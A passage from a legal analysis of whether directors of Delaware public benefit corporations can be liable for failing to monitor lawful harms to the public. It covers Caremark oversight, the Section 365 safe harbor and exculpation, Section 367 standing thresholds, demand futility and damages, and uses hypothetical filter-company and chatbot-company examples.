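According to Bubb and Cohen, every claim about a missing reporting system that has survived a motion to dismiss has involved legal compliance, which is a problem for a PBC plaintiff. Calling a risk "mission critical" helps a judge decide how blameworthy directors were for ignoring a legal risk, but so far it has not required directors to monitor a lawful one. In *SolarWinds*, Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical and still dismissed the case. Zharov (2023) observes in a student article, *In Search of the Caremark Junction*, that oversight claims about cybersecurity, diversity programs, and environmental and social matters had all failed at the motion to dismiss. Zharov also quotes a 2023 opinion in which the court said that a cybersecurity claim might survive "someday".

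A company's stated mission can also have little to do with its business. Suppose a shoe company names children's literacy as its benefit and gives away books. Running short of books would not threaten the company, and its directors might sensibly leave the program to a manager. Strine, Smith and Steel (2021), in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together*, suggest that directors start by asking how the company makes money, because the answer shows them whom the company affects. The shoe company's board would then consider its factories and customers but not literacy, whereas the filter company's board would consider water quality.

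Naming a benefit can still help prove what directors knew. When directors neglect a central risk, judges infer bad faith because the directors could hardly have overlooked it. A benefit written into the charter is just as hard to overlook, particularly when the board must set objectives for it and the company must report on them at least every two years. In the McDonald's case, Laster called employees' safety mission critical partly because employees "perform the work that affects the value of the corporation". If a PBC's charter promises to help the people who were injured, a judge could explain why its directors should have noticed the injury without describing it as a threat to the company's value.

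The three arguments are therefore stronger together. Section 365(a) gives directors a duty that they could be found to have disregarded, and the charter helps show that they knew which harms the duty covered. Existing oversight claims have a similar structure in Bubb and Cohen's analysis, where the law creates the obligation and the risk's importance to the company is the evidence that directors breached it.

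This combination makes a respectable case against filter company directors who refused to test a cartridge because they feared the result. The case against the chatbot company's directors depends on whether they wanted to avoid finding out about injuries or thought the money would protect users better elsewhere. A judge who holds that oversight covers only positive law, and takes that to mean law outside the corporation statute, would reject both claims.

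### Whether oversight should reach lawful harm

A judge considering that step would want to know what the duty of oversight is for. In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), Glasscock asked whether it exists only to compensate those directors owe duties to, or is also "a blunt but useful tool to encourage good corporate citizenship". He left the question for "academic discussion". The academics who have taken it up write about corporations in general, so applying the arguments below to PBCs is an inference.

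Strine and colleagues appear to favor a broad answer. They argue, for practical reasons, that boards should use their existing legal compliance system to deal with environmental and social matters. A company that treats workers and customers better than the law requires has a margin for error, so it is less likely to break the law by accident. The subjects also overlap, since the laws that matter most to a company tend to cover the areas where it most affects people's lives. A single committee can therefore handle a factory's emissions permits and its voluntary target for cutting emissions. Phillips (2022), in *Director Engagement*, found the case compelling and agreed that the duty of oversight gives directors a foundation on which they "can and should inform themselves".

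This supports the third premise less than it seems to. Strine and colleagues describe what follows if a company *decides* to do more than the legal minimum. They expressly decline to add to directors' fiduciary duties, whereas the scholars Stavros Gadinis and Amelia Miazad proposed changing those duties to include environmental and social considerations.

Their explanation of the overlap also implies that laws can come later than the harms they address. They write that law is most relevant where a company does most harm, because "society learns from experience". A new product can injure people before lawmakers have any experience of it, as the chatbot did, and a reporting system built around existing law will miss those injuries. The argument fits a PBC better in one respect, because its founders have already decided to do more than the minimum and written that into the charter. The board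 therefore has less excuse for leaving the benefit out of its reporting system.

Stephen Bainbridge and two co-authors took nearly the opposite position in 2008. As Bubb and Cohen describe it, they argued that the business judgment rule should protect a board that weighs the costs and benefits of a compliance program, even if it decides the program would cost more than the expected penalties. If directors may make that calculation about illegal harm, they may surely make it about lawful harm. *Massey* forbids the calculation when directors know that the company is breaking the law, but someone injured by a lawful product could not rely on *Massey*. Bainbridge's argument protects only directors who have informed themselves and deliberated, however, so it would not protect PBC directors who refuse to learn what their product does to people and therefore never weigh the harm.

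Several scholars would make directors more accountable for illegal conduct without extending the duty to lawful harm. Pollman would hold directors responsible for willful ignorance of lawbreaking and for knowing that their compliance efforts are inadequate. Pollman concedes that the line between legal risk and business risk is debatable from society's point of view, since both can benefit or harm the public. But Pollman bases the argument for accountability on society's interest in the rule of law, which lawful harm does not undermine.

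Arlen argues that oversight duties should serve society even when stockholders profit from crime. She wants the duties to be narrow, because judges lack the information to decide whether a board is doing the best it can to prevent misconduct. She mainly proposes that boards have procedures for hearing about suspected violations the company has already detected. This requirement would apply where the company or society has an especially strong interest in compliance, for example because people could be injured or killed.

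Arlen's proposal covers only violations of law, but a similar duty would suit a PBC. The chatbot company's staff already know that some users have stopped taking their medicine. A duty to pass such reports to the board would not require a judge to decide how much testing is enough or how many conversations the company should read, and it would leave directors free to decide how to respond. This may be the most promising version of a monitoring duty for PBCs, because it requires so little that directors would struggle to explain a refusal as a judgment about cost.

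Shapira identifies willful blindness as the main problem that requiring a reporting system addresses. Directors have strong incentives not to learn about decisions that put profit ahead of everything else. PBC directors have the same incentives when the harm is lawful, and perhaps stronger ones, since they would have to weigh any harm they learned about. But Shapira also says courts have not decided whether the duty covers business risks or only clear illegality.

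Zharov offers an explanation for why oversight claims have stayed close to illegality. People whom a company might injure want it to prevent the injury whatever the cost, while stockholders want it to spend only what the risk to the company justifies. Their interests in how closely the board monitors a risk coincide only when the company faces serious trouble, usually for breaking the law, which is when oversight claims succeed. PBC directors have to weigh both sets of interests even when they conflict. If Zharov is right, this balancing requirement removes one reason for limiting the oversight duty so tightly.

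Bubb and Cohen propose replacing the present duty with two. Under the duty of care, directors would need a reasonable system for monitoring business performance and major operational risks, whether or not those risks are legal ones. Under the duty of obedience, they would need a system for complying with sanctions, including those that matter little to the business. A technology company's board would have to take foreign bribery as seriously as a drug company's board takes drug safety, even though bribery is peripheral to selling software.

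The article never mentions PBCs, and lawful harm to the public doesn't fit neatly under either duty, because nobody has broken a law that carries a sanction and the harm may not threaten the company. It would fit under the duty of care if a PBC's "performance" included its named benefit as well as its profits, which seems reasonable for a company that has to measure both. Grossly negligent monitoring would then breach the duty, though an exculpation clause would protect the directors from damages. Bubb and Cohen argue that consciously disregarding the duty would be bad faith, because the directors would now know they had it. That would establish something close to the third premise, but it depends on a reform that Delaware has not adopted.

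Judges disagree about when mistreating other people counts as disloyalty to the corporation. In *Brola v. Lundgren*, decided in December 2025, Will dismissed a derivative claim against a director who had sexually harassed employees. She reasoned that employment law already provided a remedy, and she did not want the duty of loyalty to become "a general morality code". Weeks later, in *Sanford*, McCormick declined to follow her. The case concerned alleged sexual misconduct by agents of eXp Realty, a property company, and an alleged cover-up by its founder. McCormick reasoned that employees are a company resource and that misusing them for selfish purposes is disloyal.

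McCormick's broader view of loyalty is more useful to a PBC plaintiff, but even she wrote that "minimizing negative externalities is not the purpose of a derivative suit". (Negative externalities are costs that a company imposes on outsiders.) Neither judge's concern applies easily to a PBC, because its charter can name reducing negative effects as its public benefit, which makes that part of the company's business. A duty to monitor a named benefit would also require judges to enforce only a commitment that the company chose and wrote down, not morality in general. That reply is harder to make for the people the company materially affects, since Section 365(a) protects them whether or not the charter mentions them.

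No article found so far directly addresses whether PBC directors can be liable for failing to monitor a named benefit. The closest work is McDonnell's 2014 comparison of directors' duties and Lacovara's theory of obedience. This gap is weak evidence of what scholars would conclude, because until July 2026 they had almost no case law on PBCs to discuss. Bubb and Cohen dated their draft August 1, three days after Cook decided *Drakes Landing*.

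## Whether the statute's protections for directors rule the claim out

Even if a court agrees that the chatbot company's directors acted in bad faith by refusing to learn what their product does to its users, two provisions of the PBC statute might still protect them. Section 365(b) provides a safe harbor, and Section 365(c) generally keeps a failure to balance from counting as bad faith under an exculpation clause. The fourth premise, that neither provision excuses directors who consciously avoid information, is fairly strong for Section 365(b) but weak for Section 365(c).

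### When inaction is a decision

The safe harbor applies to "a decision implicating the balance requirement". The Delaware Code doesn't define "decision", but the safe harbor resembles the business judgment rule, and the Delaware Supreme Court has explained how that rule treats inaction. In *Aronson v. Lewis*, Moore (1984) wrote that the rule doesn't apply where directors have abdicated their functions or, "absent a conscious decision, failed to act", but that a conscious decision to do nothing may still be a valid business judgment.

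This line is a problem for a plaintiff whether or not the directors considered the harm. If the chatbot company's directors have never thought about medical advice, they have made no decision for the safe harbor to protect. But they also haven't consciously disregarded anything. They are careless at most, and an exculpation clause covers carelessness. If they instead discussed a plan to track injuries, heard that it would cost $3 million a year and catch perhaps half the cases, and voted it down, they made a decision. The safe harbor probably protects that decision even if most people would have approved the plan.

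The directors in the original example know they have no way of hearing about incidents and choose not to create one. Their knowledge makes the choice look like bad faith, but also like a decision. A plaintiff who proves bad faith will usually have proved that the directors made a decision, and therefore has to show that the decision fails one of the safe harbor's conditions.

A quick board resolution against monitoring would not necessarily fix the problem. In an early ruling in the Disney litigation, Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a complaint about a highly paid president whom the company had hired and later paid to leave. Although the company had plainly acted, the court read the complaint as suggesting that the directors "failed to exercise any business judgment", and let the case go forward. The directors won after a trial, so the ruling shows only that a court may look beyond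 a formal approval and ask whether anyone thought about the decision.

Nothing in Section 365(b) suggests that one informed decision protects directors every time they later fail to act. If they rejected monitoring in January for good reasons, and staff reported in June that users were giving up their medicine, the January vote would not settle how to respond to the June report. The safe harbor is therefore a stronger defense against a claim that directors never built a reporting system than against a claim that they ignored a warning.

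### Deciding without information

The statute protects a decision only if it is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment could approve. Cook reads the last condition as the test for waste, and a refusal to pay for monitoring could hardly count as waste, because it saves the company money. *Why Public Benefit Corporations?* (2016), an earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Michael Dorff, suggested that the condition was stricter than the business judgment rule and might make directors liable for merely unreasonable decisions.

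The plaintiff would do better to contest whether the directors were "informed". According to Moore, directors must learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before they make a business decision.

A board that has no reporting system could rely on the phrase "reasonably available", because information that nobody has collected is not available. A court also cannot expect directors to know the results of monitoring before they decide whether to pay for it. To make that decision, they need information about what the product might do to people, what monitoring would cost and what it would probably reveal. Directors who gathered this information and still decided against monitoring would be informed, even though they would know little about actual injuries.

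The chatbot company's directors are in a weaker position because their staff already know that some users have stopped taking prescribed medicine, and the directors could have found out by asking the person in charge of safety. The usual test for uninformed decisions is gross negligence. A judge could reasonably find it if the directors decided against a reporting system without asking whether there was anything to report, especially if they avoided the question on purpose. Otherwise a board could protect itself by keeping information from reaching it and still count as informed.

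Two obstacles remain. Under Cook's wording in *Drakes Landing*, these directors might count as informed merely because they followed the company's profits. The safe harbor also doesn't mention good faith, unlike the business judgment rule. Suppose the directors commission a thorough study, learn that the chatbot has put 400 people in the hospital, and carry on because they have privately agreed that users' health will never count. The safe harbor could still protect them, because they are informed and disinterested, and continuing to sell a profitable product isn't waste.

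Read literally, the safe harbor might protect callous directors who know about the injuries. A judge could avoid that result by following Strine, who described the protection as covering "good faith balancing", or by holding that directors who refuse to weigh an interest have not made a balancing decision. The safe harbor's omission of good faith matters less in a monitoring case, where the complaint is that directors avoided the facts, because even the literal text would not protect directors who took care not to know about the injuries.

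### The 2020 change

Section 365(c), by contrast, determines whether an exculpation clause covers a failure to balance. Under the earlier text, in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), a company could adopt a charter provision saying that a disinterested failure to satisfy Section 365 was neither bad faith nor disloyalty for purposes of exculpation and indemnification. The Delaware General Assembly's *HB341* (2020) made that the default, so it now applies to every PBC unless its charter rejects it.

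| | Before July 16, 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| If the charter doesn't address the point | Failing to balance could be bad faith or disloyalty | It cannot, unless there is a conflict of interest |
| What a company can do in its charter | Add the protection | Remove the protection |
| Failures covered | "any disinterested failure to satisfy this section" | Any "failure to satisfy that balancing requirement", absent a conflict |
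| Directors' own stock | Not mentioned | Not a conflict by itself |

The change passed with almost no opposition, by 40 votes to 1 in the House and 21 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Delaware General Assembly's official record of *HB 341* (2020). The new rule took effect when the governor signed the bill, which made no exception for existing PBCs. The bill's synopsis uses the word "clarify" for the provision about directors' stock but not for the new default, which suggests that the legislators knew they were changing the rule.

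Before the change, founders had to weigh protection from liability against how seeking it would look. Dorff had interviewed 25 social entrepreneurs, most of whom mainly wanted a legal form that expressed their values. In 2016 he pointed out that a charter clause could remove any extra risk of liability but would undercut the message those founders hoped to send. Investors could read the clause and judge its significance for themselves. Founders now get the same protection without a charter clause, and those who want to be more accountable have to opt in.

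The reference to indemnification further reduces what directors stand to lose. The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), section 145, lets a company cover directors' legal expenses, normally only if they acted in good faith. A failure to balance is not bad faith for this purpose either, so the company could pay the legal expenses of directors who never considered its users.

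### Failing to monitor and failing to balance

Whether Section 365(c) defeats the chatbot claim depends on whether a failure to monitor is a "failure to satisfy that balancing requirement". On a broad reading, the phrase covers a failure to monitor, because directors who refuse to learn about an interest have not balanced it. On a narrow reading, oversight is a separate duty that Section 365(c) does not affect.

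Yosifon (2025), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, adopts the broad reading. He observes that most of the important stockholder litigation now concerns loyalty and good faith, especially oversight, and that Section 365(c) seems to remove those claims for PBCs. He concludes that PBC directors would apparently not be liable for "bad faith oversight failures", at least where the oversight relates to balancing. He discusses this only briefly, in an essay about the power of boards that predates *Drakes Landing*, and doesn't consider the narrow reading. Cook's side remark on Section 365(c) also favors the broad reading.

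The narrow reading has some support in the text. Delaware boards owed a duty of oversight long before PBCs existed, and Section 361 preserves such general duties unless a special provision differs. The current Section 365(c) is also slightly narrower than the clause it replaced, because it refers to the balancing requirement rather than all of Section 365. The difference is small, since balancing is most of what Section 365 requires, but there is no sign in the change that the legislature meant to excuse breaches of other duties.

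For illegal conduct, the narrow reading must be right. If Blue Bell had been a PBC, its customers would have been among the people whose interests its board had to balance. If every failure to protect them were only a failure to balance, its directors could have ignored a deadly violation of food safety law without owing damages, while the directors of an ordinary ice cream company could not. Yosifon comes close to accepting this result when he writes in a footnote that PBC stockholders have no derivative claim except for failure to balance, because Section 365(a) defines what directors are supposed to do. But a court would want much clearer wording before holding that a form meant to make companies more responsible had relaxed directors' duty to obey the law.

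Lawful harm is different because the plaintiff needs Section 365(a) to create the duty, and so has to argue that deliberately avoiding information is a refusal to balance. The plaintiff can then hardly deny that the directors failed to satisfy the balancing requirement, so a stronger case for the duty also makes it clearer that Section 365(c) covers the breach.

One way to sort the cases is by whether a stockholder of an ordinary corporation could have brought the same claim. Suppose the filter company's cartridges release more lead than the law allows and its board has no system for hearing about it. Any company's stockholders could sue over that, so the claim should survive. If the cartridges release a chemical that no law limits, the claim exists only because the company is a PBC, and Section 365(c) probably bars damages. If lawsuits over the same chemical could bankrupt the company, stockholders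 could sue the board for ignoring a serious business risk, as they could at any other company. Section 365(c) would not block that claim, but no such claim has yet succeeded in Delaware.

Plaintiffs could try to avoid the provision in two other ways. First, they could argue that directors disobeyed the purpose in the company's charter. But Section 365(a) lists the named benefit among the interests that directors must balance, so abandoning the benefit is also a failure to balance. Second, they could rely on Section 366, because directors who knowingly never set the objectives and standards it calls for have disregarded a duty that Section 365(c) doesn't mention. But directors can leave injuries out of those standards, and a missing statement may not have cost the company anything.

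Section 365(c) also leaves a gap, because it deals only with good faith and loyalty. Potter Anderson's *What Litigators Need to Know About the Amendments to Section 102(b)(7)* quotes the limits on exculpation, which rule it out for acts "not in good faith" and also for "intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law". A plaintiff could argue that directors who deliberately refuse to do the balancing Section 365(a) requires commit intentional misconduct or knowingly violate the law, and so remain liable.

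No decision found so far addresses this argument, but it probably goes too far. An exculpation clause already covers careless failures to balance, so if every deliberate failure were intentional misconduct, Section 365(c) would protect almost nobody. Judges avoid readings that leave a provision with no effect. The same reasoning defeats the suggestion that the legislature meant to excuse only innocent mistakes. Courts are therefore more likely to adopt the broad reading where the harm is lawful.

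### What Section 365(c) leaves open

Section 365(c) changes how a court applies an exculpation clause and the rules on indemnification. Because it does not abolish liability by itself and contains exceptions, a plaintiff could still bring some claims even under the broad reading.

If a company has no exculpation clause, its directors could owe damages even for gross negligence, and a plaintiff who complains that they made an uninformed decision might not need to prove bad faith. Such companies are uncommon. *Cooking Caremark?*, an article about the 2022 extension of exculpation to officers, refers to the "ubiquity" of these clauses for directors. The clauses date from the 1980s, when *Smith v. Van Gorkom* had alarmed directors and insurance for them had become a problem. The 2020 bill also clarified that repealing a clause does not remove protection for what directors did while it was in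 force, unless the clause provided otherwise at the time. Stockholders who learn about the injured users therefore usually can't remove the directors' protection afterward.

Directors with a conflict of interest lose the protection as well. Suppose one of the chatbot company's directors owns the firm that supplies its medical data and would lose the contract if anyone traced the bad advice to her firm. Section 365(c) would not shield her if she kept the board from asking about injuries. It is less clear whether her conflict would expose the other directors, a question Cook left open.

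Under Section 365(c), a director's interest in the company's stock is not a conflict by itself unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation. According to the synopsis, the same rule decides whether directors are disinterested under the safe harbor. A plaintiff therefore can't get around either provision merely by pointing to the directors' shares, even though owning stock is the most common incentive for directors to put profit ahead of the company's users. *A Strong First Step* (Dorff, 2025) reports that two other scholars, Dana Brakman Reiser and Thomas Joo, expect executives to favor profit because their pay depends on the share price.

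A charter can also opt out by providing that a failure to balance does count as bad faith or disloyalty. Investors who want directors to face consequences could insist on such a clause before investing. It is harder to obtain later because a Delaware board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and few boards will propose to make themselves liable. An opt-out also works better if the charter explicitly mentions monitoring, since directors could otherwise dispute whether balancing requires it.

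Exculpation also doesn't prevent a court from issuing orders other than damages, such as an injunction, as the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* (2023) notes in discussing officers. Section 365(c) applies only "for the purposes of" exculpation and indemnification, so a total refusal to balance may still be bad faith for any other purpose. But if directors satisfy the safe harbor, they have committed no breach for a court to correct.

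Officers have the least protection. Since August 2022 a charter has been able to exculpate certain officers, but not for claims brought by the corporation or on its behalf, including derivative suits. Section 365(b) protects only "a director". Officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so an officer who hears that the chatbot is harming people and hides it from the board could face a claim for damages that neither provision blocks. A chief executive who also sits on the board might face the same claim for what they did as an officer.

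It is hard to show that the officer breached a duty. Section 365(a) assigns the balancing to the board, and the Delaware McDonald's opinion refers to warnings that "the corporation" will suffer harm. The officer would argue that harm to users is not harm to the corporation. But the same passage requires officers to gather the information they need to do their jobs and to report to the chief executive and the board. A PBC's board needs to know about injured users to do its balancing, so an officer who conceals those injuries arguably breaches that duty even if the company is never harmed. This argument is untested, but Section 365(c) is less of an obstacle to it than to any claim against independent directors.

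### The debate over weak enforcement

Dorff has long thought that PBC directors face little risk of liability. In 2016 he noted that only stockholders can sue over balancing and that in a small PBC the stockholders are often the directors. The Southwestern Law Review (2025) printed nine scholars' responses to his 2024 book on benefit corporations, along with his reply. He reported that most of them agreed with him on how the statutes work and how weakly they bind directors, but that they disagreed about whether that weakness matters.

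Dorff thinks the statutes are "imperfect enforcement tools" but "excellent reinforcement tools". He expects a board that already cares about its mission to use the balancing requirement to think through the social cost of each decision, and the company's employees, investors and customers to help hold the board to that mission. He adds that law can shape conduct without punishing anyone. Directors of ordinary corporations would rarely be penalized for neglecting profit, but their lawyers keep telling them that they must maximize it, and they behave as if a court might check whether they do.

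That is a good reason to think an unenforceable duty to monitor would have some effect. Directors who haven't thought about injuries might ask about them if reminded of their duty. The argument is weaker for directors who are avoiding the subject, because they already suspect the answer.

McDonnell agrees with Dorff that liability is extremely unlikely and that damages will generally be unavailable, but finds this more discouraging. A sincere founder wants to tell investors and customers that they can sue if the company betrays its mission, and that promise is worth little if the suit is bound to fail. Dorff has acknowledged that the statutes will eventually need stronger enforcement, but he wants more companies to adopt the form first. McDonnell would strengthen enforcement now, even if that drives away founders who mainly want profit. A Delaware founder can already strengthen it somewhat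 by opting out of Section 365(c).

Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, is more skeptical of benefit corporation statutes. He thinks they permit what was already allowed while giving a false impression of reform. He argues that even ordinary directors have no enforceable duty to enrich stockholders, because courts defer to any decision that might conceivably benefit stockholders. In his view, directors get into trouble only if they admit to some other aim, as the founders of Craigslist did when they disparaged making money from their website. His argument concerns the Model Act, so it applies less well to Delaware's balancing requirement. But his point about admissions also applies to monitoring, since a director who asks in writing not to be sent injury figures is in far more danger than one who never asks for them.

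Stronger enforcement might not improve monitoring. Brakman Reiser, as Dorff summarizes her, points to British community interest companies, which cap dividends, and to Romanian social enterprises, which must devote a fixed share of profits to their purpose. Those rules protect money for the mission, but a company could follow them without learning that it was hurting people. McDonnell prefers to give employees, customers and communities a part in decisions, partly because they know things directors do not. Someone chosen by the chatbot's users would probably have heard about the medicine before the board did.

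Yosifon doubts that PBCs will be gentler than other companies. The statute lets directors decide what the public good requires and then protects them from most challenges, which he expects to encourage bold risks. He imagines a PBC that develops AI and exists partly to protect the environment. Its board might accept severe damage to the area around its power supply because it believes faster progress in AI will do more for the environment in the end. The directors could probably rely on the safe harbor if they had studied the damage before making that choice. They could not if they had refused to find out about it, but Section 365(c) would probably still spare them from paying damages if they had no conflict of interest and the damage was legal.

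## Who could sue, and what a court could order

The fifth premise is that someone can sue over the chatbot company's failure to monitor public harms, and that a court can grant a remedy. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, many investors own enough shares to sue. But the board can usually take control of the lawsuit, and a court may have nothing to award if the harm cost the company no money.

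### Why injured users cannot sue the directors

Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code provides that a PBC's directors owe no duty to the people the company affects, even though they must weigh those people's interests. A user who stopped taking her medicine therefore can't sue the directors for ignoring her health. She may be able to sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, as she could if it were an ordinary corporation.

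A user's lawyer might argue that Section 365(a) itself creates a duty to users. Section 365(b) rules out duties that arise "by virtue of the public benefit provisions or § 362(a)", and Section 362(b) defines "public benefit provisions" as provisions of the company's charter, so a literal reading leaves room for that argument. It would almost certainly fail, because Section 367 reserves lawsuits over balancing for people who own enough stock. The user could buy shares, but she would then be suing as a stockholder, and damages in a derivative suit go to the company.

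### How many shares a plaintiff needs

Under Section 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing requirement must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The $2 million threshold applies to listed companies worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's listing shows how much difference this makes. A funding round in late May 2026 valued the company at $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion, which only very large investors could have assembled. In November the company sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic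 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) confirms the price and that trading began on November 19.

At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly one 750,000th of the company. The number changes with the share price, because Section 367 measures the shares' value on the day the suit is filed. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day closing price of just over $97, at which about 20,600 shares would have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the company's co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters, but this does not affect the test, which counts shares and not votes.

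A pension fund could meet this threshold through its ordinary investments. An advocacy group with a large enough endowment could also meet it, and would still own the shares after the lawsuit. The threshold is a bigger barrier at a private PBC, where the founders and a few funds may own nearly all the shares and nobody else can buy in. MPower's plaintiffs met it easily only because they held nearly 30% of the company.

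Plaintiffs must also satisfy the ordinary conditions for derivative suits, which Section 367 leaves in force. Section 327, for example, requires a plaintiff to have owned stock at the time of the events in the complaint. An activist who reads about the injured users in June and buys shares in July can't sue over what the board ignored in May. Investors who first bought Anthropic's stock on the exchange could likewise sue only over what its board has done since the listing.

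### Whether a monitoring claim enforces the balancing requirement

Section 367 sets a minimum shareholding for "any action to enforce the balancing requirement". If a claim that directors failed to monitor harm falls outside those words, a stockholder with a single share could bring it.

The legislature tightened this section in 2020. The earlier version, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), provided that stockholders above the threshold "may maintain" a derivative lawsuit to enforce "the requirements" of Section 365(a). A smaller stockholder could have argued that this permission did not forbid anyone else from suing. The current version prohibits such suits by plaintiffs below the threshold, including "any individual, derivative or any other type of action". Calling a lawsuit individual rather than derivative therefore won't avoid the threshold, but a plaintiff can still argue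 that the claim enforces some other duty.

That argument works well for illegal harm. The stockholders of any corporation could bring the same oversight claim without Section 365(a), so the threshold shouldn't apply to it.

A plaintiff suing over lawful harm faces the same dilemma under Section 367 as under Section 365(c), which protects directors from damages for failing to balance. The duty to look for lawful harm comes from the balancing requirement, so a suit over that duty is hard to describe as enforcing anything else. Sections 365(c) and 367 also use nearly the same words, and a judge would probably give them the same meaning. A plaintiff with $2 million of stock can at least avoid discussing Section 367, and so does not have to concede that the claim is about balancing before the parties argue about damages.

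Section 367's ownership threshold doesn't seem to apply to a suit to make the company issue the statement that Section 366 requires at least every two years, because Section 367 mentions only Section 365(a). A stockholder with one share could presumably ask a court to order a missing statement, including the objectives and standards that the board must set. Since Section 366 says the company must give the statement to its stockholders, the plaintiff would have a good argument that the right is personal and that nobody needs to ask the board first. The statement would show whether the directors had chosen to measure injuries, though the suit would not force them to do so.

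### How the board can end the case

Before bringing a derivative suit, a stockholder who qualifies under Section 367 must still either ask the directors to sue or show that such a demand would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court set out the current test for futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021).

That case began with a plan to let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his Facebook stock while keeping voting control. Stockholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defense, and it paid the stockholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A union pension fund then sued the directors to recover that money for the company, arguing among other things that they had been careless in approving the plan. The fund never asked the board to sue. Facebook's charter had an exculpation clause, and the Supreme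 Court affirmed the dismissal.

Under the test the court adopted, a judge asks three questions about each director in office when the stockholder sues. Faruqi & Faruqi's *Refined Aronson Standard Affirmed* gives the wording of the test's opening part.

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Would the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
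3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, the stockholder may sue without first asking the board to do so. Otherwise the directors keep control of the claim. Hogan Lovells' *United Food & Com. Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* notes that the test examines the decision about whether to sue "rather than the decision being challenged". A court may therefore find directors fit to decide whether the company should sue over a problem even if they handled that problem terribly.

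Exculpation matters to the second question. When the court decided *Aronson* in 1984, a plaintiff who showed that directors had made a badly uninformed decision had also shown that they might have to pay damages, and people who might have to pay can't be expected to judge the claim fairly. Today, directors protected by an exculpation clause cannot owe damages for carelessness. They have little to fear from a lawsuit about it, so the court presumes that they can consider the demand impartially. Holland & Knight (2021) expected the decision to make early dismissals easier to obtain.

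Suppose the chatbot company has nine directors, so the stockholder needs a yes to at least one of the questions for five of them. The director whose firm supplies the medical data counts under the first question if the contract is valuable enough to her. Two others work for her firm and count under the third. The remaining six are independent, and the stockholder can count them only under the second question, by alleging specific facts that show bad faith.

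If the harm was illegal and the six directors deliberately ignored it, all six would face a real threat of damages, and the suit could continue. If the harm was lawful, Section 365(c) probably protects them from damages. The answer for each of the six is then no, which leaves a yes for only three of the nine directors. The suit ends without the judge having to decide whether PBC directors have a duty to monitor public harms. This may be the most practical reason why no court has settled the question, and why none may do so soon.

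A charter that opts out of Section 365(c) would change the result at this early stage, because the six directors could owe damages. The timing of the suit matters too. If five new directors had joined the board a month before the stockholder sued, they would not be liable for what the old board ignored, so a majority of the board could judge the demand.

The same rule makes the remaining gaps in Section 365(c) harder to use. The section doesn't protect directors from injunctions, but a derivative suit seeking only an injunction would normally have to go through the board, because an injunction wouldn't make the directors personally liable for money. An officer who hid the injuries could owe damages, but the directors would decide whether the company should sue that officer unless enough of them were implicated or beholden to him. They might well want to sue an officer who had deceived them,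 though they would be less willing if he were a chief executive they admired.

A stockholder can ask the board to sue, although making the demand normally concedes that the board is able to consider it. If the directors refuse, a court will usually treat the refusal as a business judgment. But if the demand letter gives a detailed account of injured users, the board can no longer claim that nobody told it, and a later plaintiff could use the letter as evidence of what the directors knew.

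A direct suit, in which the stockholder claims a personal injury, requires no demand. Delaware courts decide whether a suit is direct by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. Bad management usually harms the corporation, so defendants would call a monitoring claim derivative. The stockholder could reply that PBC investors have a personal right to have the board run the company as Section 365(a) requires, and that Section 367 refers to "individual" actions to enforce that requirement. This argument is reasonable for a plaintiff who wants an order rather than money. But the legislature may have included "individual" only to stop small stockholders from avoiding the ownership threshold by suing directly.

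### When there is nothing to recover

Damages in a derivative suit compensate the corporation for its own loss. The money from the Boeing settlement, for example, went to the company, not to the families of the people who died.

Suppose the filter company's directors refuse to test the cartridges because they fear the result, and the chemical makes people in some of the 1,500 affected homes ill. Suppose also that the plaintiff somehow overcomes the obstacles posed by the board and Section 365(c). The damages would depend on who ultimately paid for the harm.

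| What happens next | The company's loss | The difficulty for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator fines the company $2 million | $2 million | A fine usually means that the company broke a law, so its PBC status adds little |
| Customers leave, and profits fall by $3 million | $3 million | The claim resembles one about ordinary business risk |
| The company settles families' injury claims for $6 million | $6 million | An ordinary corporation would have faced the same risk |
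| Families pay $5 million in medical bills and never sue | Nothing | The corporation has no loss to recover |

The last row shows the case that a PBC's directors are supposed to consider and an ordinary board may ignore, and it produces no damages. The more of the harm the company pays for, the more the suit resembles one that any corporation's stockholders might bring. A monitoring duty that existed only because of the named benefit would therefore produce the least in damages where it added most to an ordinary board's duties.

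Even the middle rows are less promising for a plaintiff than they look. Replacing every cartridge would have cost $4 million. If the company lost $3 million in profits because it didn't find the defect, the directors could argue that their ignorance saved it $1 million. A judge might dislike that argument, but the plaintiff would have to answer it and present evidence that testing would have caught the defect in time.

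Stockholders' damages normally make up for a fall in the corporation's value. Because a PBC exists partly to provide its named benefit, a plaintiff could argue that polluted water is also a loss to a company whose purpose is clean water, and measure that loss by the $4 million needed to fix the pollution. The theory has some appeal, but no known Delaware decision has accepted it. A court can also make disloyal directors give up profits they made personally, even when the company lost nothing. That remedy would apply to the director with the data contract, but not to independent directors who gained nothing from the harm.

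### What a judge could order instead

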